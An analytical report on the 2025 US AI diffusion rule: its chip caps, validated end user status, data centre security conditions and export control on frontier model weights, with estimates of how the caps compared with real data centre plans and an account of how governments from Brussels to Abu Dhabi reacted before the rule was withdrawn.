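The building had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services handling unclassified data, and an accredited assessor had to certify this every year. BIS gave owners until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security requirements. These included server areas without windows, and either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The owner also needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". BIS did not say who might seize them, but a host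 government is an obvious possibility, and a cloud company could do little to stop one.

The company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from firms headquartered in Tier 3. It also had to stop depending on equipment and services that the US Federal Communications Commission lists as security risks, including products from Huawei and ZTE. This could be expensive for a telecoms company in Southeast Asia or the Gulf with a network full of Huawei equipment. The cost depended on whether the requirement covered the whole corporate group or just the data centre, which the guidelines don't make clear.

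Some conditions reached well beyond the data centre. An approved company had to

- follow the US rules on investing in Chinese technology companies as if it were American
- have no ties to the military or military-intelligence bodies that BIS restricts
- report Chinese shareholdings and lending above a very low threshold
- refuse unescorted access to people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services.

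An Emirati investment group that wanted a large AI data centre might therefore have had to give up unrelated deals with Chinese firms.

To check on owners, BIS required an inventory of the chips at each site twice a year. Owners had to keep records for five years and let officials inspect their records and facilities. NVEUs, but not UVEUs, also had to give BIS lists of their customers. A UVEU had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data centre and 60 days before moving chips from one country to another.

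An applicant for NVEU status also had to explain how it could verify that its chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested using ping times, the time a message takes to travel to a nearby secure server and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 200 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance because network congestion also causes delays. The method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't locate a missing one.

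An owner that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse it further chips and licences. Even if owners had done nothing wrong, BIS could revoke the status of a country's NVEUs and, where appropriate, a UVEU's permission to operate there if either government withdrew from the arrangement between them. The guidelines do not mention returning chips already installed, so a revocation would probably not have shut down a data centre immediately. But companies replace AI chips every few years, so an owner that couldn't buy new ones would have fallen behind quickly.

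### Who would have owned the chips

The limits on each channel determined how much of a country's computing power its own companies could own. Suppose four American cloud companies, each with a million H100-equivalents, build as much as the rule allows in one Tier 2 country. Together they would have 280,000 H100-equivalents there. Local companies without validated status could have the basic allocation of 50,000, ignoring small orders. American companies would then own about 85 per cent of the country's new computing power.

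If BIS approves a local company as an NVEU, that company can add 100,000 chips under the limit for the end of 2025, and the American share drops to about 65 per cent. Under the 2027 limit of 320,000, the share drops to about 43 per cent, assuming that the American companies do not grow. Local ownership was therefore quite possible under the rule's limits, if local companies had the money and could get approval.

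The procedures made it harder for a company from a Tier 2 country to own chips than the numerical limits alone did. An American or Japanese company made one application and could expect an answer in about a month. A Malaysian company had to apply for each country, meet extra conditions that depended on its location, and perhaps wait for its government to reach an agreement with Washington. It also had to give its customer list to a foreign government, which its American competitor did not have to do. Many companies would have found it simpler to rent chips from the American competitor.

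The Biden administration intended American ownership, and the White House described it as essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". On an ordinary day, it matters little to most users who owns the chips. A Malaysian bank can run a model on chips that belong to an American cloud company, and the rule did not restrict running models for such customers. Ownership matters more in a dispute, because the US government can give orders directly to a company headquartered in the United States, and that company has far more to lose by refusing than a Malaysian owner would. A Tier 2 government that wanted computing power it could count on in a dispute with the United States would have had good reason to prefer local owners, even though they too would have needed American approval to grow.

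### Whether the caps would have made a difference

The best available test of the caps is to compare them with the data centres that companies were planning. Companies never had to comply with the caps, so there is no record of refused orders.

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) compared the 50,000 chips that a Tier 2 country could license over three years with the 100,000 in a single data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI had recently completed. (The article calls the chips A100s, but the allocation would have covered about 158,000 of that older chip, so the figure of 50,000 must refer to H100s.) xAI was training frontier models, and BIS was trying to keep that kind of training out of Tier 2. The comparison therefore confirms that the cap was low enough for BIS's purpose, but it doesn't show whether a country would have run short of chips for ordinary uses.

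Plans for data centres in Tier 2 countries are a better guide. Companies usually describe these plans in megawatts, which have to be converted into numbers of chips. A GB200 chip uses roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling. At that rate, a country's whole basic allocation would fill a data centre of about 40 megawatts, which is medium-sized for 2025.

In Malaysia, YTL Power was preparing to open a 20-megawatt AI data centre in mid-2025. TechNode Global quotes analysts at MIDF, a Malaysian investment bank, who believed GB200 servers were already being installed. In Portugal, the British company Nscale later announced plans to provide Microsoft with about 12,600 chips of the similar GB300 type at Sines. In Abu Dhabi, a huge campus was announced in May 2025, just after Washington had decided to drop the rule. Its developers planned to open the first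 200 megawatts in 2026. In India, press reports in January 2025 said Reliance Industries planned a three-gigawatt data centre at Jamnagar.

The table shows how these plans would have compared with the caps. It assumes that each site holds only AI chips and that each chip has a TPP of 40,000, which is probably too low for the GB300.

| Plan | Approximate TPP | Compared with the country's basic allocation | Compared with one NVEU's limit at the time |
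|---|---|---|---|
| YTL, Malaysia, 20 megawatts | 400 million | About half | Well below |
| Sines, Portugal, 12,600 chips | 504 million | About two-thirds | Well below |
| Abu Dhabi, first 200 megawatts | 4,000 million | 5 times | Slightly below the limit for late 2026 |
| Jamnagar, India, 3 gigawatts | 60,000 million | 76 times | 12 times the limit for 2027 |

These figures are rough, because data centres also hold other equipment and plans measured in gigawatts often shrink or arrive late, but the conclusion does not depend on precise numbers. One modest AI data centre could have used half of a country's allocation for three years, so Malaysia and Portugal would probably have reached their caps quickly if they had relied on ordinary licences. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would have passed theirs with a single large project.

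With NVEU status, by contrast, the Malaysian project fits easily within the limit, and the first phase in Abu Dhabi barely fits. Only a project the size of Jamnagar is far too large, and Reliance was unlikely to finish a three-gigawatt site by 2027 anyway. So for serious projects, BIS's decision on whether to approve the owner mattered most.

The Portuguese project is a harder case because its supplier, Nscale, was British. As a UVEU, Nscale would have needed about 180,000 comparable chips in total before it could put 12,600 of them in Portugal. It was a young company that had announced larger projects in Britain, Norway and Texas, so it might eventually have reached that total, but it would have had to build those sites first. Otherwise, the chips would have had to come under Portugal's own allocation, or Nscale would have needed NVEU status, if BIS allowed a British company to have it.

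The best argument that the caps were generous is that most Tier 2 governments had no plans that would have used even a small part of their allocation. Tier 2 had about 150 countries, and 50,000 H100s for each comes to 7.5 million. In early 2025, all the countries outside the United States and China together had about a tenth of the computing power in Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset. India's national programme to provide computing power to researchers and start-ups had arranged access to about 34,000 chips by May 2025, which would have fitted under India's cap even if all of them had been new H100s. Several companies were supplying the chips, so some could have come in as small orders that didn't count towards the cap.

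BIS estimated that the whole rule would add just 800 submissions to its paperwork, which suggests that officials expected it to affect few companies and a small number of very large orders. The estimate looks low, since exporters had to submit a certificate for every buyer that used the small-order exception.

The 7.5 million figure overstates how many chips Tier 2 countries could have used, because they could not trade their allocations. Malaysia, for example, could not have used Turkmenistan's spare capacity. Demand for large AI data centres was concentrated in a few places with cheap power, available land and rich investors, and the caps would have mattered there. SIA, the chip industry's association, called the approach "poorly calibrated, uninformed by accurate data, market realities, and industry expertise". Its members stood to lose sales, but the rule gave India and Malta the same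 allocation, which supports its complaint.

The NVEU limits are easier to defend, because they rose over time and were large enough for most of the projects that companies could realistically build by 2027. But they depended on BIS and foreign governments reaching agreements quickly. A developer has to order chips and secure electricity years ahead, and a bank deciding whether to lend for a data centre in Johor would have wanted to know whether the owner would get approval. BIS had published how many chips an approved owner could have in each quarter up to 2027, but not how long approval would take.

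## The control on model weights

Limits on chips would have achieved little if a company in a Tier 2 country could buy a frontier model that someone else had trained. BIS therefore added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of the most capable closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. It was the first US export control on model weights.

BIS chose to control the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish their designs, and rivals can work out much of the rest, but good weights come only from months of training on thousands of chips. Whoever has the weights can also remove safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping to make a chemical weapon.

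Morrison Foerster reports that BIS told its enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, so no company ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091. The best way to judge the control is to apply its text to the models that developers have released since.

### Which models needed a licence

The entry covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. This total included later training, such as fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model to a task), but not collecting and preparing data. BIS thought it pointless to control smaller models, because their weights were already in data centres around the world and foreign developers had comparable models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time.

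BIS exempted open-weight models whatever their size. The White House said the rule did not "in any way inhibit" developers from publishing weights. BIS argued that open weights let small research groups test whether models are safe and let small firms build products such as translation apps. It also noted that no known open model had reached 10^26 operations. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". BIS cited a 2024 report on open models by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that had urged the government to gather more evidence and develop the ability to act on it quickly.

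A company could also train a published model further and keep the result to itself. The new model stayed outside the control if the extra training came to no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. (Perkins Coie gives the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25, exactly a quarter of the main threshold.)

The last exemption was for closed models below a threshold that moved with the best open model, but BIS described that threshold in two inconsistent ways. The preamble uses capability, saying that BIS would not control closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". Only the note to the entry has legal force, and it uses training compute instead. It exempts a closed model trained with fewer operations than the number needed to train a model as capable as the best published one.

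Under the note, the control starts at whichever of two numbers is larger:

threshold = max(10^26, F)

F is the number of operations needed to match the best published model. If a developer published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the control would not apply to any closed model trained with fewer operations, even one that was better than the published model.

GLM-5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, shows how the floor would have worked in practice. Z.ai says that the model uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and that it trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, which gives

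6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

This figure leaves out some later training, but even three times as much compute would be far below 10^26. If GLM-5 was the best published model at the time, F was about 7 × 10^24, so the threshold stayed at 10^26 and the floor would not have exempted any more models.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released as a closed model in February 2025, took several times 10^26 operations to train. GLM-5, which can be downloaded, does better on most common benchmarks, so Grok 3 would be exempt under the preamble's version but still controlled under the note. The note's result is strange, because BIS included a floor on the grounds that nobody would bother to steal a model if they could download a better one.

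BIS might have avoided this result by setting F higher than Z.ai's own figure. If a developer trains partly on the outputs of a stronger model, its figure leaves out the computing that went into the stronger model. Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS to do so, and the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could give technical opinions. But Perkins Coie read the note as referring to the minimum number of operations needed, and better training methods lower that minimum over time.

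### Who could hold the weights, and where

The AIA exception, which let companies from partner countries receive chips, also covered controlled weights. A company headquartered in Tier 1 could store the weights anywhere outside Tier 3 if the building met BIS's security terms for approved data centres. An American developer could therefore store its model in Malaysia to serve customers there faster, under the same security terms it had to meet in London.

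In addition to the general requirements for buildings and staff, AGORA's copy of the regulation has specific rules for weights. The owner must keep them on machines that no other organisation uses, and must limit how fast data can leave through every connection to them. If the permitted rate is high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, users may reach the model only through a narrow interface, such as one for asking it questions. For a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, that rate is

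10^12 bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

A popular chatbot sends out far more text than that, so the stricter requirement would have applied to most commercial services. These services already work through narrow interfaces, so the main change would have been monitoring and limiting the flow of data.

Companies headquartered outside Tier 1 needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial. The preamble is inconsistent here too. One passage applies that presumption to every application, while another gives Tier 1 destinations a presumption of approval. The regulation's test is where a company is headquartered, so a Polish company with a data centre near Frankfurt could expect a refusal.

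Even with National Validated End User (NVEU) status, a Malaysian company could not store a controlled model in its own Malaysian data centre unless a Tier 1 company operated the building.

The control also affected people inside the United States, because US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in Tier 1, so an Indian engineer on the staff of an American laboratory could work with the weights. The exemption did not cover a visiting Indian researcher.

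### Models trained abroad

BIS applied the control to foreign developers through a new foreign direct product rule. Earlier versions covered chips from factories that used American equipment. The new version treated model weights as the product of a data centre, so weights trained abroad came under US law if the chips used to train them were also subject to it.

Suppose a French company trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips near Paris. It can send the weights to a German company under the AIA exception. It needs an American licence to install the model on a Polish bank's own computers, and will probably not get one. It can't avoid the licence requirement by fine-tuning the model on chips that US law doesn't cover, because the rule also covers modified versions.

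Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) called the scope of this provision "breathtaking" and predicted that few closed models would fall outside it. The lawyers also questioned how foreign developers would learn they were subject to US law, and whether they would accept that. A developer that depends on buying more Nvidia chips would have good reason to comply.

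The French company could also publish the weights. It would then need no licence, and both the Polish bank and the Chinese military could download the model. BIS reasonably argued that wide access to open models has wide benefits, but the rule still required a licence to sell the same model to the bank alone.

### Training and fine-tuning in Tier 2

A validated end user needed permission from BIS to train a controlled model, even in part, at a site outside Tier 1, or to rent chips to a company headquartered outside Tier 1 for that purpose. The first requirement applied to American companies as well. Microsoft, for example, could have run a frontier model in Malaysia as a UVEU but would have needed permission to train one there.

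The regulation did not impose this ban on a Tier 2 company that bought its chips under an ordinary licence. A company that obtained its country's whole basic allocation would have had enough chips to reach 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS could have made the ban a condition of the licence, and probably would have, since it intended the allocation for models "short of the frontier". Without that condition, the company could have trained a frontier model and used it at home, because 4E091 required a licence only for sending weights to another country or another user.

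For companies renting chips in the United States, BIS relied on a warning to cloud providers. A provider that helped a company headquartered outside Tier 1 train a controlled model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

Validated end users could fine-tune a controlled model in Tier 2 using up to 25 per cent as many operations as its original training. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could be fine-tuned in Malaysia with another 5 × 10^25, about seven times the estimate for GLM-5's initial training. Adapting a model to Malay legal documents would take a tiny fraction of that. The limit could matter for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving a score. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much computing for this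 stage of Grok 4 as for its initial training, so a developer using a similar method could not have done the whole stage in Tier 2.

### Use without possession

BIS placed no new limits on using a model through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model in someone else's data centre. BIS also wrote in the conditions for validated end users that renting chips for inference was "not prohibited". The table compares a local company in Malaysia with an American company that has a data centre there.

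| Activity in Malaysia | Malaysian company | American company |
|---|---|---|
| Use a controlled model through an API | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rent chips to run a model it may lawfully hold | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hold a controlled model's weights | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Allowed in a secure data centre |
| Fine-tune a controlled model | Through the developer's service | Allowed up to the 25 per cent limit |
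| Train a controlled model as a validated end user | Permission needed | Permission needed |
| Download and change an open-weight model | Allowed | Allowed |

A Malaysian ministry could therefore have used the best American models for translation, programming or medical research on much the same terms as an American customer. It could not have inspected the weights, run the model on a network cut off from the internet, or kept an old version after the developer withdrew it. Some governments want these things. In August 2025 Google made its Gemini models available on machines in customers' own data centres, and Singaporean government agencies were among the early customers. Google does not publish how much computing it uses to train its models, but if a Gemini model was above the threshold, giving such an agency control of the weights would probably have required a licence that BIS would have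 refused by default.

BIS's one promise about continued use was that it would prohibit API access and rented inference only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. This would have reassured an American cloud company, since its Malaysian data centre would not lose customers to its data centre in Virginia. It offered much less to the Malaysian customer, because BIS could restrict access through both data centres at once. The customer's access depended on the developer and on the US government, which cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

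### Copying, thresholds and open substitutes

BIS wanted to refuse most requests to move model weights because they are easy to copy, and a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. A cluster of 50,000 chips fills a large building, but the weights of a frontier model fit on a few hard drives. One objection to the whole approach is that weights are too easy to copy for licensing to work, since a thief can take them without applying for a licence.

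The security terms probably mattered more than the refusals, because leading developers already kept their weights private and sold access. But a developer that kept its weights in the United States was not exporting anything and did not have to adopt those terms. The control would therefore have protected copies of the weights held abroad, such as in Malaysia, but not necessarily the originals in the United States.

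Critics could also point out that the entry covered almost no models when BIS published it. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked*, which describes a draft of the rule, says that no closed model was then thought to exceed the threshold. BIS wanted the control in place before the next generation of models arrived, and the release of Grok 3 five weeks after the rule supported that timing. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about ten models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

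Using training computing as a proxy for capability is harder to defend. BIS cited evidence that more computing produces better models "given a fixed model architecture", but developers keep changing their architectures and training methods. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations by October 2026. Epoch AI also concluded that OpenAI probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

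One argument for BIS's computing threshold is that developers set a computing budget before training starts, so they know early whether a model will need a licence. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and a developer can train a model to do well on them. BIS also said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold as models grew. But if the aim is to restrict a particular dangerous ability, progress in training methods is a reason to lower the threshold. Computing power is a useful first test of which models deserve a closer look, but 4E091 made it the main legal test.

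Open-weight models also weaken the control. BIS assessed in January 2025 that they were less powerful than the best closed models. Later measurements support this but differ on the size of the gap. Epoch AI had put the lag at about a year in November 2024. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it found an average lag of about three months. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023; most of the best Chinese models are open. These studies compare different groups of models, so they do not show that the gap shrank and then grew.

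The gap between models can also be larger in the areas that worried BIS than in benchmark averages. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

A lag of three to twelve months would still have given the control some value. BIS hoped that staged access would give researchers time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread worldwide. A few months is useful for fixing software that a new model can break into, but it would only delay a hostile state from gaining a capability.

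For a Tier 2 government, an open model a few months behind the frontier could be worth more than API access to the best one, because nobody can withdraw a file it has already downloaded. The government might have to accept a Chinese supplier, though. BIS put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, but the listing restricts exports to Z.ai and doesn't stop anyone from downloading its models. Stored at one byte per weight, Z.ai's GLM-5 is about 744 gigabytes and fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200s. A ministry could have imported about 200 such servers a year under the diffusion rule's exception for small orders.

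## How governments reacted

Governments had four months to respond to the diffusion rule, from its release on 13 January 2025 until BIS announced its withdrawal on 13 May. The caps blocked no shipments in that time, so governments were reacting to limits they expected to face. Nobody knows what Poland or Malaysia would have done if they had used up their allocation before finishing a data centre.

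Poland and Switzerland protested early, although both had plenty of room under their caps. Their ministers worried about later years, but they also kept asking why Washington trusted them less than their neighbours.

### The European Union and its single market

The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected on the day of the rule's release. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners responsible for technology and trade said they were concerned about limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's economic and security interest, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already complained to the Biden administration and hoped to settle the matter with its successor, which took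 office a week later.

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) said that the rule challenged the working of the single market because it put member states in different tiers, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate in February.

Under the diffusion rule, a distributor in Munich could have sold H100s to a firm in Hamburg without a licence, but not to one in Kraków. Euronews (2025) asked whether an importer moving chips within the EU would have to apply for a licence in Austria. BIS would have issued the licence, so a sale between two European companies would have had to wait for US approval.

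The rule also created difficulties for the EU's shared supercomputers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the public body that buys and owns the largest of them, is based in Luxembourg, a Tier 2 country. Read literally, the headquarters test would have required it to get a licence to install H100s even in Germany, a Tier 1 country. BIS might have exempted such a body, but in December 2024 the EU had also chosen Luxembourg and Greece, both in Tier 2, as sites for "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports fears that the controls could derail plans to train models on European machines.

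Washington could have answered the single-market argument by pointing out that the EU itself requires permission to move the most sensitive dual-use goods between member states. But European governments agreed on those controls themselves and apply the same list of goods in every member state. The single-market argument is therefore a stronger objection to ranking member states than to American control of the chips as such, and Virkkunen and Šefčovič did not dispute that control.

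The ranking would have been easier to defend if BIS had explained it. On 19 February Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official at the Commission, told MEPs that the United States "has simply not given us an explanation for their choice". Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy* reports that some MEPs were annoyed that he knew so little. He said the Commission wanted a negotiated solution, but that talks were on hold until the new administration had settled its position on AI. The MEPs also pressed him about American tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the Commission had to deal with at the same time.

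The Commission also tried to stop member states from negotiating separately. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reports that the Commission was collecting written comments for a single European response to BIS and had asked governments to tell it about any bilateral talks. The Commission had good reason to worry, because a country that won promotion to Tier 1 for itself would have had less reason to argue for the rest. The rule also encouraged separate deals, since a country could double its cap only if its own government gave assurances.

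The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that its public docket for the rule, BIS-2025-0001, had received 67 comments by mid-May. In one of them, the Czech Confederation of Industry, a business group, called the new country list unnecessary and asked BIS to use the country groups already in the export regulations. If BIS had based Tier 1 on its trusted group A:5, then Poland, Switzerland, India and all the EU members outside Tier 1 except Cyprus and Malta would have moved up. Taiwan, which makes the chips, would have moved down because it belongs to A:6.

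In Parliament, Borys Budka, the Polish chair of the industry committee, put the committee's questions to the Commission on 11 February. He asked how the Commission would protect the 17 countries and whether it would speed up AI chip production in the EU, according to a machine-translated record on the website of the Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party. The debate ended without a resolution.

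On the same day, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced in Paris that the EU would put €20 billion towards AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. She presented them as a way for Europe to catch up in AI, not as a reply to the diffusion rule. The plan would have been hard to reconcile with the rule. At 40,000 TPP per chip, one gigafactory would have about 4 billion TPP, five times a Tier 2 country's basic allocation. To build one in Poland, which was in Tier 2, the owner would have needed BIS to approve it as a validated end user. The plan also depended on imported chips, because no European company made a competitive substitute for Nvidia's.

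The Commission had not won any change to the country list by the time BIS dropped the rule. It welcomed BIS's decision, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*.

### Poland and the Baltic states

Poland was the most persistent of the EU members in Tier 2. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, told parliament days before the rule came out that Poland would become a European leader in building AI factories. His deputy, Dariusz Standerski, then had to explain on the radio what a cap of 50,000 chips meant for that plan.

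Standerski said the cap would not halt Poland's development of AI in 2025 or 2026, because the country was using less than 10 per cent of the new limit, but that it was a problem in the long term. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) also quotes Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist who had headed a state-funded AI research centre. He was much more pessimistic, saying that Tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence".

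The two men were describing different uses of the same chips. If Poland had fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents, it could have added ten times as many under ordinary licences by the end of 2027. That would have been plenty for universities and the government's Polish language model project, but it would not have been enough to compete with the largest American developers, and BIS did not intend it to be. Standerski's worry about the long term was also reasonable, because one medium-sized commercial data centre could have used up the whole allocation.

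The Polish government initially responded by seeking clarification through its embassy in Washington, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). On 15 January, a deputy foreign minister, Jakub Wiśniewski, met the American ambassador to discuss the rule. The American side promised further consultations at technical and political levels, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025).

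By February, Polish officials were more critical. Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) quotes Standerski telling a parliamentary committee that the decision "is incomprehensible". He warned that it could harm economic relations with the United States and affect investment elsewhere in Central and Eastern Europe. Gawkowski raised the matter with US Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris that month.

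In March, according to a Reuters story reposted by Froggyweb, Standerski called Biden's decision "irresponsible" and said the outgoing administration could not give a specific reason for it. He described talks with the new administration as "very constructive" and saw a "big chance" that Poland would move up to Tier 1. This was a minister's hopeful assessment during negotiations, and Poland was still in Tier 2 when BIS abandoned the rule.

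The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly objected to their countries' exclusion from "Paragraph (a) to Supplement No.5 to Part 740", the list that defined Tier 1 (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*). They warned of artificial divisions in the single market and harm to their national AI industries, and offered to work with the Commission and Washington. They did not ask the United States to scrap the list. Like Poland, the three countries depend on the United States for their defence against Russia, so they had more reason to seek a place in Tier 1 than to question Washington's right to decide who belonged there.

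In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, expected little short-term effect but said that the rule threatened EU unity. The European Commission's efforts to track bilateral talks suggest that it saw the same risk.

### Switzerland

Because Switzerland is outside the EU, it could not use the single-market argument. Its economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked instead what his country had done wrong. "Are they security concerns? Is it to slow down development in Switzerland?" he told the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag*, as quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. He was already in contact with Washington and said he would try to overturn the decision.

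Parmelin also argued that the United States would hurt itself. He said that researchers at the federal technology institute ETH Zurich use Nvidia chips and that some of their work benefits American companies. Google and other US firms also have research centres in Switzerland. Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland* notes that he would not say whether Washington had at first listed Switzerland as a trusted country and then removed it.

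The Swiss debate used better figures than most. CH++, a Swiss science and technology non-profit, calculated that the country's allocation of 790 million TPP would cover about 16,500 of the newest chips, which implies nearly 48,000 TPP per chip, somewhat more than a GB200 has. CH++ thought Switzerland's 20 largest companies could easily use 60 per cent of these chips, or about 9,900.

An upgrade of the national supercomputer, Alps, could have used up the rest. Replacing its 10,752 Nvidia chips one for one with GB200s would take

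10,752 × 40,000 ≈ 430 million TPP

or 54 per cent of the Swiss allocation. Together with the 20 companies, that comes to more than the whole allocation. But Maria Grazia Giuffreda, associate director of the supercomputing centre, said that it had enough chips for the time being and was thinking of an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. BIS had not yet set caps for those years, so the centre could not tell whether it had a problem. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI centre at EPFL, the federal institute in Lausanne, complained about the same uncertainty. He said it was impossible to plan five years ahead without knowing whether orders would go through.

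In April, Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs hired the American law and lobbying firm Akin Gump. The secretariat confirmed that the firm was helping it with AI chips but gave no details of the contract. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* adds that, according to Swiss newspapers, the contract also covered any lobbying against the 31 per cent tariff that President Trump had just announced on Swiss goods. The secretariat's director was in Washington that week, her second visit in a fortnight. Switzerland was now negotiating with the Trump administration over both chips and tariffs, and the tariff threatened far more of its economy. Switzerland was still in Tier 2 in May.

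### Israel

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, to exempt Israel from the chip restrictions, according to two unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). Netanyahu and Lutnick met in Washington on 7 February, before the Senate had confirmed Lutnick, so he could not yet have granted the request. Within days, Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* (2025) reported that the restrictions would stay and that officials at Israel's finance ministry were holding talks on "the required arrangements".

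Israel's economy ministry also told the business newspaper Globes that it was working with industry and other parts of government on legislation that would "meet current US standards". Such legislation was closer to what BIS had asked of Tier 1 countries than a request for a waiver was. Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* reports that an earlier Israeli government had begun a similar process with Washington. Israel was to consider ways of preventing leaks in return for a forum on strategic technology, but the government fell and the work stopped. This may be one reason Israel was placed in Tier 2, though BIS never confirmed it.

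The Israeli parliament's innovation committee held an emergency meeting, and Ynet's *Left out of the future* argued at the time that Israel's decline in AI had begun well before the rule. When Washington changed the policy, Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich praised the decision and said it would help Israel remain a key economic partner of the United States, according to Israel National News.

### India, Singapore and Malaysia

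India's first public response was cautious. Official sources told the news agency PTI on 16 January that the government was evaluating the rule's likely impact (Rediff, *India Assesses Impact of US AI Chip Export Restrictions*, 2025). The electronics and IT ministry began discussions with other parts of the government, according to Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission*.

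India then dealt with the question through its wider relationship with Washington. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Trump on 13 February, they agreed to draw up a plan by the end of the year for large-scale American AI infrastructure in India. Their joint statement also promised cooperation on access to AI processors. India got a political commitment to discuss chip supply, but its tier did not change. It had more to offer than Switzerland because American companies wanted to build and sell in a market of 1.4 billion people.

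American officials suspected that smugglers were sending chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. In late February Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that the transactions were worth about $390 million. The police had acted on an anonymous tip, so the case was not a response to the diffusion rule, but it showed a Tier 2 government enforcing its law against the kind of trade that worried BIS. In May Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that the country's trade talks with Washington covered access to advanced AI chips and tariffs on medicines.

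Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* in March that Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country to make sure that servers reached the data centres they were meant for. Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules on data centres. BIS said it hoped to encourage governments to change their own controls in this way. But Washington's request concerned smuggling and would have made as much sense without a cap on legitimate buyers, so the episode is weak evidence that the cap gave the United States leverage.

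### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The two Gulf states had more money for data centres than almost any other Tier 2 country. The new cap mattered more to them than the licence requirement, which was already in force.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both offered the new administration investments. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told Trump in January that his country wanted to invest $600 billion in the United States over four years. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and chairman of the AI company G42, visited the White House in March. The press reported before the visit that he would ask for easier access to American chips. After the visit, the White House announced that the UAE had committed to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years.

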